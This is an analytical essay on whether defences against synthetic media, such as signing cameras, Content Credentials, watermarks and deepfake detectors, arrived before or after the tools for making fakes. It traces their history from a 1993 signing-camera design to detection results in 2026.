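# Did defensive tools lag offensive ones in the history of synthetic media?

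## Synthetic media as a test of putting defences first

Synthetic media is images, video, audio and text that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. It includes both a film actor's dubbed voice and a fraudster's copy of a stranger's voice. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* quotes nearly the same definition, which the US government adopted under President Biden, describing synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not. A generator is an AI system that produces synthetic media.

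Synthetic media generators have both lawful and harmful uses, and some researchers addressed the harmful ones early. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya, 2019) considers how people should publish and release such work, given that others may misuse it. A more general proposal, differential technological development, underlies that question. It calls for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Most areas of AI are too young to show whether protection ever does arrive first, but synthetic media has a long enough history for us to date both the fakes and the defences against them.

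### Four kinds of defence

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine made a picture, a recording or a passage of text. It is usually trained on many genuine and synthetic examples. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of fakes it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Because a detector works from the content alone, it needs no cooperation from the forger or the company behind the generator. However, it depends on traces that a newer generator may no longer leave.

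Provenance records start from the genuine item instead. A camera or editing program computes a short digest of the file, signs it with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches the signature to the file with information on its origin and edits. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes the purpose as helping viewers verify where content came from and what happened to it on the way. But the lack of a record doesn't show whether a photograph is genuine or fake, so the method's usefulness depends on how many cameras, editing programs and websites support it.

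A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator puts into its output, such as a faint pattern across the pixels of an image or a statistical tilt in the choice of words. A matching program then tests for the signal. This works only if the generator's developer cooperates. A forger can avoid the test by using a generator that adds no watermark, or by taking a model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run and modify) and deleting the step that adds it. Unlike a watermark, a label is a notice telling viewers that content is AI-generated, and a website may show one based only on the uploader's word.

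The remaining defence is removal backed by laws that require websites to take down certain content, often after the person depicted complains, and penalise those that refuse. Because copies spread, a website can also compare new uploads with the fingerprints of known images. A fingerprint, or soft hash, is a compact summary of an image that changes little when someone crops or recompresses it. Removal comes after publication, when some of the harm has already happened.

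*Media Integrity and Authentication*, an early 2026 Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, compared signed provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), the report concluded that no single technology reliably separates AI-generated media from authentic media, and that relying heavily on any one of them risks misleading the public.

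Official surveys include a slightly wider range of defences. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) is the US standards agency's overview of technical approaches. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on reducing risks posed by synthetic content*, the draft also covered stopping generators from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Such blocking can delay the public's ability to make fakes but does nothing about those that already exist, so it belongs with the question of when offensive tools become available.

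### The proposal, from Bostrom to Sandbrink

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, about threats to humanity's survival. Bostrom argued that a ban probably won't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their sequence. He therefore advised holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities, since a technology that many people share is extremely hard to contain. He treated as neutral any development that helps offence and defence equally, unless it came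 from countries that "we identify as responsible".

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) finds this view too dismissive of bans. A ban, like a door lock, can be worth having even if it doesn't stop the most determined people.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that delaying a technology can matter even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, because it also matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. The passage is quoted in *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the effect of timing. In one extension of its economic model, a technology can pass from a bad state to a good one as people find remedies for its harms. The rate at which this happens is λ(l, t), where l is the scale the technology has reached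 and t is time, and it is assumed to stay level or fall as l grows. For example, if λ is a constant 0.5 a year at small scale, the expected wait for a remedy is 1/λ, or two years. At a scale where the rate has halved, the wait is four years. If the rate does fall with scale, a year of restraint early on is worth more than a year of restraint after the technology has spread.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn the idea into something that research funders and regulators could use. In their own summary of the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies by how they act on the risky one:

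- A safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it was.
- A substitute technology achieves similar benefits with less risk.

Watermarks are safety technologies in this scheme because they change the generator. Detectors and provenance records are defensive. A substitute might be a synthetic voice that resembles no living person, for a customer who only needs a narrator. Takedown laws fit less neatly, although Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in a broad definition of technology that includes the design of institutions. The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, classifies seat belts and airbags as defensive in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, but they could also count as safety technologies because they modify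 the car.

The paper sets two conditions for the idea to be of practical use. People must be able to anticipate or identify the impacts of a technology, and they must be able to intervene in the relative timing of technologies. The authors find that both are "sometimes viable", and their claims grew more modest over time. The original version, *Differential technology development* (2022), proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation and held that it could still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. The revision of December 2023 offers "one lens" for generating policy options that then need wider scrutiny. By the time of the journal article, Sandbrink (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the name itself had gone. (Later defence-first proposals, such as Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, keep closer to Bostrom's original ambition.)

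Synthetic media seems likely to meet the foresight condition, one of the two, fairly well. Sandberg argues that impacts are easier to anticipate when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when improvement is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly or under control. A program whose only function is to put one person's face on another's body clearly meets the first of these criteria. A general-purpose language model does not. Sandberg counts general-purpose technologies among the hardest to judge, but still cites language models as an example of incremental progress, where one could foresee new kinds of scams and disinformation by extrapolating from what earlier systems did.

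Timing looks much harder. From a survey of past bans, Sandberg concludes that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. In the survey's nearest precedent, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code is so easy to copy. Sandbrink and colleagues concede much of this, writing that delay may be difficult when progress does not depend on one actor or a few coordinating ones (quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on their paper).

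Acceleration is more promising, for a reason Sandberg takes from the theory of unilateral action. If a harmful project needs only one willing developer, someone will probably pursue it by mistake. The same logic favours a protective project, which needs only one willing funder. But it applies less obviously to getting a defence used than to inventing it. One laboratory can build a signing camera, but its signatures are of little use until browsers and social networks check them. From Sandberg's argument, we would therefore expect researchers to develop defences early but everyday use to come late.

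The two conditions also work against each other. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate requirements for managing a technology's risks and examines the dilemma between them. People can still steer a young technology but do not yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, it has users and investors who resist change.

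### Four dates, two lags and a share

Four dates describe the race between a kind of fake and a defence against it:

1. Offence demonstrated (O₁): someone first shows in public that the technique works.
2. Offence in public hands (O₂): people without special skills or access can use it, through a download, an app or a paid service.
3. Defence demonstrated (D₁): someone first shows in public a method that counters this kind of fake.
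4. Defence in ordinary use (D₂): people encounter the defence in the products and services they already use, without having to seek it out.

The research lag is D₁ − O₁ and the deployment lag is D₂ − O₂. Each is negative if the defence came first. Bostrom's desirable sequence requires working defences before offensive tools are widely available, so a negative research lag is not enough to satisfy it and the deployment lag must be zero or less.

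An invented case shows how far the research lag and the deployment lag can diverge. In March 2010 a laboratory demonstrates a program that tells handwriting from machine-drawn imitations. In June 2012 another group demonstrates a generator that copies any person's handwriting from a few scanned letters. A free app lets anyone do the same in January 2014, and banks build the detector into their cheque scanners in July 2019. The research lag is minus 27 months, because the detector came first. The deployment lag is plus 66 months, so forgers had the app for five and a half years before banks were using the detector.

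A little algebra shows where the lead went:

deployment lag = research lag + (D₂ − D₁) − (O₂ − O₁)

The defence was demonstrated 27 months before the offence, but it took 112 months to get from demonstration to ordinary use, while the offence took 19. The defence therefore came into use 66 months after the offence (−27 + 112 − 19 = 66). To eliminate this deployment lag, the banks would have had to adopt the program within 46 months of its demonstration, or the app's makers would have had to hold the app back for another 66 months. The second option is defence-first sequencing, which means withholding a capability, or access to it, until a defence is in use.

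Dates alone can make a widely available defence look good even if it works badly, so a third measure, coverage, is also needed. Coverage is the share of real-world fakes, or of real-world media, that a deployed defence handles correctly. If the banks' new scanners process 40% of all cheques and catch 75% of the forgeries among them, coverage is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30% of forged cheques. That assumes forgers choose their banks at random, but sensible forgers would use banks without the scanners, which would lower coverage. What to count depends on the defence: for detectors, the fakes that people actually circulate (with false positives reported alongside); for provenance records, the media that reaches viewers with its record intact; for watermarks, the output of all generators in use, including those that add no watermark; and for removal, the unlawful items that come down in time to matter.

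The dates also need care. A defensive method from 2010 may fail completely against a generator from 2012, in which case the research lag is negative even though the method gave no protection against it. Dating "ordinary use" takes judgement, since a defence may reach banks years before private citizens. If a defence has not yet reached ordinary use, the deployment lag is still growing and we can give only a minimum.

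### The dual-use objection

Many people would reject the whole comparison, arguing that a generator is not a weapon. Film studios, advertisers and people who have lost their voices all use generators. Calling such a tool "the offence" seems to assume that its arrival was bad.

Nielsen makes a more general version of this objection, which is that the same technology can be defensive for one person and offensive for another. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also tempt that country to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack deters such an attack by threatening devastation. Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are clearly protective overall, can help an aggressor who denies them to the other side. Informed people also disagree about whether brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering are defensive, and Nielsen doubts that the category of defensive technology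 is defined well enough to guide funding decisions.

For synthetic media the difficulty is real but smaller, because the four dates apply to a misuse and not to a machine. A generator counts as offence only in so far as it lets people make a particular kind of harmful fake. If an image generator draws convincing landscapes in one year and convincing likenesses of private individuals two years later, the offence dates from the likenesses. The opposing purposes are then fairly clear, since a caller who imitates your daughter's voice to get money and a program that flags the imitation are on different sides whatever one thinks of voice synthesis in general. This also deals with what Bostrom called neutral developments. A better generator can supply better training examples for detectors as well as better fakes, and one can still ask which of the two reached ordinary people first. (Theories of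 offence and defence ask the further question of which side a technology favours in the long run.)

Under this solution, a lag measures only exposure. A deployment lag of five years means that people could make a certain fake for five years before most of its targets had any protection. That does not mean the developers should have waited, because waiting would also have kept the tool from everyone with a good use for it. The four dates do not measure that loss, or the harm that a defence can do. A forger can test fakes against a public detector until one passes, and a provenance record that names the photographer may put the photographer in danger.

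## Signed photographs, from a 1993 camera design to Content Credentials

Provenance records are more than twenty years older than deepfakes. In November 1993 NASA filed a patent application for a digital camera that signs its own pictures. Its inventor, Gary Friedman, an engineer at the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was worried about image-editing software. Friedman (1994) wrote in *The trustworthy digital camera* that every picture in the newspapers had by then undergone some digital alteration, from removing noise to attaching heads to other people's bodies. An editor who doubted a film photograph could compare the print with the negative, but a digital camera produces only a file, which anyone with a computer can change without leaving physical evidence.

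### Friedman's camera

The design relies on public-key cryptography, in which a secret private key and a published public key form a mathematically linked pair. Friedman (1993), in *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The camera takes a picture and saves it as an ordinary image file.
2. A processor in the camera computes a hash of the file, which is a much shorter string of digits. Changing a single bit of the picture produces a very different hash, and it is practically impossible to construct another meaningful picture with the same hash.
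3. The camera encrypts the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into a tamper-resistant chip. The result is the digital signature, which the camera saves as a second file.
4. To check the picture later, anyone can give a free program the picture, the signature and the camera's public key. The program computes the hash afresh, decrypts the signature to recover the original hash, and compares the two.

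If m is the picture and H the hash function, the camera stores the signature s = E(H(m)), where E is encryption with the private key. For a disputed picture m′, the program tests whether D(s) = H(m′), where D is decryption with the public key. If one pixel of m′ differs from m, the hashes differ and the test fails. A forger would need the private key to sign the altered picture. Friedman suggested using the public key as the camera's serial number and printing it on the body, where anyone could see it.

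A signature of this kind shows only that a file hasn't changed since it left the camera. A forger could project a doctored picture on a wall and photograph it with a signing camera. Friedman anticipated this. The granted patent, *Digital camera with apparatus for authentication of images*, describes a camera that adds a coloured border to each picture, showing the date, the exposure settings, the focus distance and the distances to prominent objects in the scene. The camera signs the border along with the picture. In a photograph of a projected image, all the objects would be at nearly the same distance, which would reveal the forgery.

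The patent also specifies a separate pair of keys for each camera. Friedman conceded that a determined person might eventually discover a private key, but this would discredit only that camera's pictures. Three years after the first application, in *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) also sought to prove when and where a picture was taken, using protocols in which the camera communicates with a base station before and after a series of shots.

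### Canon and Nikon

Polaroid sent executives to California to hear about the camera design, but the company collapsed before it could license it, Friedman (2020) recalls in *I invented a camera whose output could be authenticated*. According to Friedman, Canon released its Data Verification Kit in 2003, and Nikon released its Image Authentication Software three years later. Both were for expensive professional cameras. Canon's second kit consisted of a dedicated card reader and verification software, according to an announcement that Danisch (2004) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Canon's Image Data Verification Kit DVK-E2 ?*. The photographer had to turn on a camera function that appended a code based on the image's contents.

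Computerworld reported that the Associated Press used Canon's system. Nikon aimed its software at police forces, insurers and news agencies. Canon's system also had a formal security certification from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA, 2007).

Both systems failed. In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft (2010) announced that it had made manipulated pictures that Canon's own software accepted as genuine, and ElcomSoft's analyst thought the system could not be fixed. Canon acknowledged in a service notice, *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, that all three of its kits may pass retouched images as authentic, and offered owners only the number of the support centre. In April 2011 ElcomSoft (2011) reported the same result for nine Nikon models and said that Nikon had not answered its warnings.

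According to Friedman, breaking one camera's security undermined all the others, which his separate keys were meant to prevent. The episode is therefore weak evidence against signing at capture and better evidence of low demand. Neither company repaired its product, and hardly anyone seemed to mind. Friedman, who is not a neutral witness because he believes both companies stole the idea, concluded that few people had bought the kits and that interest in the problem was weak. Years earlier, a lawyer friend had dismissed the invention, saying that a side that doubted a photograph would simply hire its own photographer. By 2011, about six years before the first deepfakes circulated, the two camera makers had tried the defence and let it lapse.

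### From human rights footage to an industry standard

From about 2011, the human rights group WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which writes privacy software, built apps for verifiable photos and video because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026), who works at WITNESS, recalls asking the big technology companies, including Apple in around 2016, to build this capability into every camera, and concludes that "we were too early".

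Deepfakes changed the companies' minds. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, and the BBC and Microsoft backed a parallel effort for news called Project Origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, drew on both, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It writes the standard for the provenance records known as Content Credentials. Nikon joined the coalition in 2021 and describes itself as the first camera maker to do so. By September 2025 the coalition had more than 300 members. Unlike the kits of the 2000s, the standard is open, so one company's software can check another company's pictures.

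In October 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Friedman noted that it cost $9,125. In 2025, Sony released the first camcorder with them, and Google added them to a phone, the Pixel 10.

### Inside a Content Credential

The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification, divides it into three parts:

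- Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture, what an editor did to it or whether AI had a part in it.
- The claim ties the assertions together by referring to each of them.
- The claim signature is the camera's or program's digital signature on the claim.

C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard kinds of assertion. Every record must contain two of them, a list of actions (such as "created" or "edited") and a hard binding, which contains a hash of the file. If a forger changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If the forger then rewrites the hard binding, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and rewriting the claim invalidates the signature. This system adds intermediate hashes to Friedman's procedure so that one signature covers both the picture and the statements about it.

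Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a mathematically valid signature proves little unless you know whose it is. The signer therefore needs a certificate, in which an authority vouches for the key's holder. C2PA introduced an official trust list of such authorities in January 2024 and later opened a programme for approving cameras, editing software and checking software. Certificates expire, but a signer can add a timestamp from an independent service to show that the file and its record existed while the certificate was valid.

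Records accumulate as people edit. Suppose a photojournalist's camera signs a picture and an editor crops it with software that supports the standard. The software checks the camera's record, notes the result, and writes a new record that contains a hash of the cropped version and lists the original as its "parent". If a designer then puts the cropped picture into a montage, the montage gets a third record that lists the picture as a "component". A reader can follow these records back to the camera. But the montage does not normally contain the uncropped photograph, so the reader can't recompute that photograph's hash and has to rely on the editing software's note that the camera's record was valid at the time.

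### What a valid record proves

A valid record from a trusted signer shows that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file and that the signer's certificate traces back to the trust list. C2PA states explicitly that this does not make the content true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that cryptography cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene was genuine, so a picture of a staged scene can have a valid record. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in software that ignores the standard, the next person to sign it implicitly vouches for the crop.

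Even the narrower guarantees are in doubt. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. They advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found that two approved checking programs can give different results for the same file, that the displayed time of signing may not be the original one, and that some data, such as the location, can lie outside the protected part of the file. Results can also change over time. A picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

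C2PA has partial answers. Timestamps are supposed to prevent such expiry, and the unprotected regions exist so that people can remove sensitive details without invalidating the whole record. Golaszewski and colleagues think a second signature would handle removals more safely. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, as did C2PA in version 2.3 of the specification. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest.

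Nikon's return to signed photographs shows how hard it is to fix a failure after release. On 27 August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to an existing camera, the Z6III. It confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had meanwhile got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only kept new users from getting certificates, so cameras that already had one were unaffected. Nikon then announced in an email that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon Rumors reproduced the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

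This response was much better than the silence of 2011. But revocation helps only if checking software looks for it, and the C2PA specification makes that step optional, partly because looking up a certificate can compromise the viewer's privacy. Heise's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature on such an image as valid, while another approved tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

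### When a website strips the record

Most people see photographs on websites that resize and recompress uploads, which often deletes the record. If the record survives, the outcome may be worse, because a genuine photograph then fails the check. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that any re-encoding changes the file's bytes and so breaks the hard binding, even when the picture looks identical. A website can avoid this by writing a new record that declares the resizing, but only if it supports the standard.

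C2PA's remedy is a "durable" credential. Before publication, the signer stores a copy of the record in an online repository and embeds an identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark. If a website strips the record, checking software can read the identifier and fetch the copy. Without a watermark, the software can compute a fingerprint of the picture and search for near matches, though C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Both methods are optional, and both identify a picture less strictly than a hash does. An attacker may be able to make a different picture that matches a genuine one's fingerprint, so that the software retrieves the genuine picture's record for it.

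### Apple, governments and broadcasters in late 2026

Apple took a separate route in September 2026, when it published the design of Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). The image sensor itself signs the raw pixel data before the phone's operating system can alter it. The phone also gets one timestamp from Apple before the picture and another after it, to establish when the picture was taken. If the photographer wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signatures, apply minimal processing and sign the result. The photographer can edit the normal photo freely, and the reference version still shows what the sensor recorded.

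Apple criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching their records after capture, so that a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed, and for potentially tying a picture to a person or a device. Each Apple sensor has its own key, much as Friedman proposed in 1993, but every finished image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Gregory considers this the most reliable method of capture so far, but photographing an existing picture remains a concern. He notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Developers raised the same problem in online discussions that InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises, and objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

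Public bodies are still running trials. On 6 October 2026 the British government said it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* directs people who want to check an item to free tools such as Adobe's Inspect, which had accepted the revoked Nikon signature earlier in the year.

Broadcasters met in Tokyo a week later to compare progress. They want records to survive from the camera to the viewer's screen, but much is still missing, according to the columnist Kodera (2026) in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"). Newsrooms now receive a growing number of signed still photographs. For video, Adobe's Premiere supports the standard but specialised news-editing software does not, and stations would also have to upgrade their archives, video servers and encoders. Sony and Reuters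 have demonstrated a workflow that carries signed live footage as far as the editing stage.

### Proving what is real

Many early supporters hoped that signatures would help expose fakes, but Kodera finds that the task is now to sign what is real. Signing is voluntary, so a forger will leave a fabricated picture unsigned, like billions of honest pictures. Some AI companies do attach Content Credentials to their generators' output, but forgers can choose other generators. A photographer who wants to be believed, however, has a strong reason to sign. Better generators may also make detectors less reliable, but they do not weaken signatures. Signing real pictures also addresses the problem WITNESS met in Syria, where the danger was that people would deny real events.

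The main objection is that people may distrust honest footage that has no signature. Many people film important events on old or cheap phones, and no archive footage from before the 2020s has a Content Credential. In C2PA's explainer, the answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe". C2PA replies to the objection that it does not intend a two-tier system, that signing is optional and that the standard is free for anyone to implement.

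That hesitation is justified, because viewers can still draw inferences from a missing record, however good the intentions behind the scheme. Suppose 10% of the pictures in circulation are fake and forgers never obtain a valid signature. If 5% of genuine pictures carry a record, an unsigned picture has a 10.5% chance of being fake (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95)), so a missing record is almost no evidence of forgery. If 80% of genuine pictures carry one, the chance rises to 36%. C2PA's reply therefore works well at today's low adoption but becomes weaker as adoption grows, because doubting people who don't sign their pictures becomes more reasonable. Cheaper signing devices would shrink that group, but each person still in it would face more suspicion.

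Privacy is the other major concern, since a record that helps a court can also help secret police find whoever was filming. The core C2PA standard does not require a name, and identity is an optional extension. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a human rights organisation protects the person who filmed police violence by removing identifying information, and the verified record still improves the footage's chances of being admissible in court. Gregory has long argued that trust in an image should not depend on knowing who took it, and praises Apple for keeping the two separate. Protecting identity has drawbacks in both systems, because C2PA's allowance for removals creates regions that a forger can alter, and Apple's uniform signature requires everyone to trust Apple.

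### The four dates

Signing protects against any alteration of a photograph or recording, so the dates depend on the offence one has in mind. For deepfakes they are:

| Date | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Offence demonstrated (O₁) | Researchers transfer one person's expressions to another person's face in live video | 2016 |
| Offence in public hands (O₂) | A free face-swapping program becomes available | January 2018 |
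| Defence demonstrated (D₁) | Friedman's camera design | November 1993 |
| Defence in ordinary use (D₂) | Not yet | After December 2026 |

The Associated Press's use of Canon's kit doesn't count as ordinary use because readers of its pictures couldn't benefit directly, and the kit had failed before deepfakes existed. A stronger candidate for the start of ordinary use is 2025, when signing reached the Pixel 10, though most viewers still have to seek out a checking tool, as the instructions for the British trial show.

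The research lag is about minus 22 years, and the deployment lag is almost nine years so far. The defence is still not in ordinary use 33 years after it was demonstrated, while the offence took about two years to get there (−22 + 33 − 2 = 9). Counting the Pixel 10 as ordinary use would cut the deployment lag to about seven and a half years. The defence did not come first against manual retouching, the threat Friedman was responding to, because newspapers were already printing doctored pictures in 1993.

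Coverage is low, although no single figure measures it. Only some new cameras and phones sign their pictures, Apple's mode is off by default, and most ways of uploading a photograph remove its Content Credentials before anyone sees the picture.

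## Detectors for faked images and video

Detectors, unlike signatures, can be used on any picture or video. Like the signing camera, they have a history that begins before deepfakes.

### Photo forensics before deepfakes

Image forensics was an academic field by the early 2000s. Researchers wrote programs that searched photographs for signs of editing. If someone hides a person by copying a patch of grass over them, for example, the picture contains two nearly identical patches of grass. Lighting that comes from two directions or a region that has been compressed more times than its surroundings can also reveal an edit.

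Few people outside universities used these methods. In 2008, American newspapers put a missile-test photograph released by Iran on their front pages before it was found to be a Photoshop hoax, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, called analysts' work "more art than science". Analysts had few commercial tools and relied on their own background and experience.

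In *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), the amended call for proposals for its Media Forensics programme, DARPA wrote that the playing field "currently favors the manipulator". To change this, the agency wanted a single platform that would detect manipulations automatically, describe how someone had made them, and judge the integrity of the whole image or video. The platform would also find related pictures in large collections, which might help to confirm a doubtful one.

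MediFor therefore began about two years before the first deepfakes circulated. Its main concern was editing software, although DARPA's description also mentions automated manipulation algorithms. (The programme is now complete, and DARPA followed it with another, SemaFor.)

### From swapped faces to whole scenes

The technique behind many early fakes was already public when DARPA asked for proposals. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, describe as two neural networks working against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D looks at a picture and estimates the probability that it is genuine. Training adjusts D to maximise

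log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))),

where x is a genuine picture, and adjusts G to minimise log(1 − D(G(z))). If D gives a generated picture a 10% chance of being genuine, G's score is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If G improves until D gives its picture a 90% chance, the score falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3. After training, the developer discards D and keeps G.

A GAN's discriminator is itself a detector, so the GAN improves by removing the traces that its discriminator can find. An outside detector has to look for the traces that remain.

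In 2016, Face2Face transferred expressions between faces in live video. At the end of 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and in January 2018 the free program FakeApp let anyone do the same. BuzzFeed used FakeApp that year to make a fake video of Barack Obama as a warning. Academic interest came after the scandal over the pornographic videos. Mirsky and Lee count three papers on deepfakes in 2017 and more than 250 from 2018 to 2020.

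A face swap alters one region of genuine footage, but a diffusion model can generate the whole frame. Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise from it step by step, and they became widely available after the release of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Video generators came later. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) lists seven released between July 2025 and March 2026, three of them with open weights. The fastest of the three, LTX 2.3, takes about three minutes on a single data-centre chip to make a five-second clip of a person giving a speech.

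### How a detector learns

Most modern detectors are neural networks too. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, describe a fairly simple one that they built at the Alan Turing Institute in London:

1. They took a large set of videos with the labels "real" and "fake". No person appeared in both the training videos and the test videos, so the network could not succeed by memorising faces.
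2. A program found and cropped the face in up to 50 frames of each video, which gave about 380,000 training pictures.
3. A network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects examined each face and produced a probability p that it was fake.
4. The training procedure compared p with the label, adjusted the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.
5. A second network took what the first had extracted from each frame, in order of time, and gave a verdict on the whole video.

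A common measure of error is the log loss, which is −log p for a fake and −log(1 − p) for a genuine item, where p is the detector's estimated probability that the item is fake. A detector that always answers 50% has a log loss of log 2, or 0.69. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an answer of 99% for a genuine video has a log loss of 4.6.

Training a detector strengthens any pattern that separates the fakes in its training set from the genuine videos, whether or not other fakes share it. The easiest patterns to learn are often quirks of the generating software, such as a faint seam around a swapped face. Richings and colleagues found evidence of this in their own detector. They had labelled the videos only as real or fake, but the network's internal features formed separate groups for different kinds of fake. They also found that a detector not trained on "avatars", which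 are videos animated from a single photograph, placed them somewhere between genuine videos and face swaps.

Researchers at Canada's Vector Institute identify five assumptions behind current detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*. The first four are that fakes have visible seams, have characteristic frequencies, flicker between frames, and lack biological signals such as blinking or the slight colour changes of a pulse. The fifth is that these clues survive compression and video calls. All five held reasonably well for the face swaps of the GAN era, but none holds reliably now. For example, when a diffusion model generates the entire frame, there is no seam to find.

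### Blinking eyes and a million-dollar contest

The clues that detectors rely on can disappear as generators improve. In June 2018 Li, Chang and Lyu published an early detection method that looked for unnatural blinking. Early fake faces blinked too little because generators learned from photographs, and people seldom publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. Richings and colleagues note that more advanced generators have largely overcome the problem.

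The usual alternative to choosing clues by hand was to train a neural network on many examples. FaceForensics++ (2019) supplied 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 manipulated ones, and became a standard training set. Facebook, now Meta, then paid for a much larger test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ran from December 2019 to the end of May 2020 and offered $1 million in total prizes. More than 2,000 participants submitted over 35,000 models, VentureBeat reported, and the best reached 82.56% accuracy on the public test videos.

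The organisers chose the winners using a hidden set of more than 10,000 videos. Facebook had made these harder by altering frame rates and quality, adding overlays, and inserting unrelated pictures between frames, according to Engadget. The set also included videos from outside the collection that Facebook had made for the contest. The top model was 65.18% accurate on this set, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). That model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th, Meta (2020) reported later that month. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that, on the hidden set, only 60% of submissions did at least as well as a program that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake.

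The winner's famous 65.18% is probably the geometric average of the probabilities that its model gave to the right answers, not the share of videos it classified correctly. The winning log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, so Facebook seems to have converted one figure into the other. If so, the share of videos classified correctly may well have been higher, but the drop from the public set to the hidden one was still large.

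According to Fortune (2020), Facebook's researchers were somewhat encouraged that models that did well on the public videos also tended to do well on the hidden ones. They took this as a sign that the same techniques would work on new kinds of deepfake, but this was shortly before detectors had to deal with diffusion models.

### Detectors against the fakes of 2024 to 2026

Later studies mostly report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

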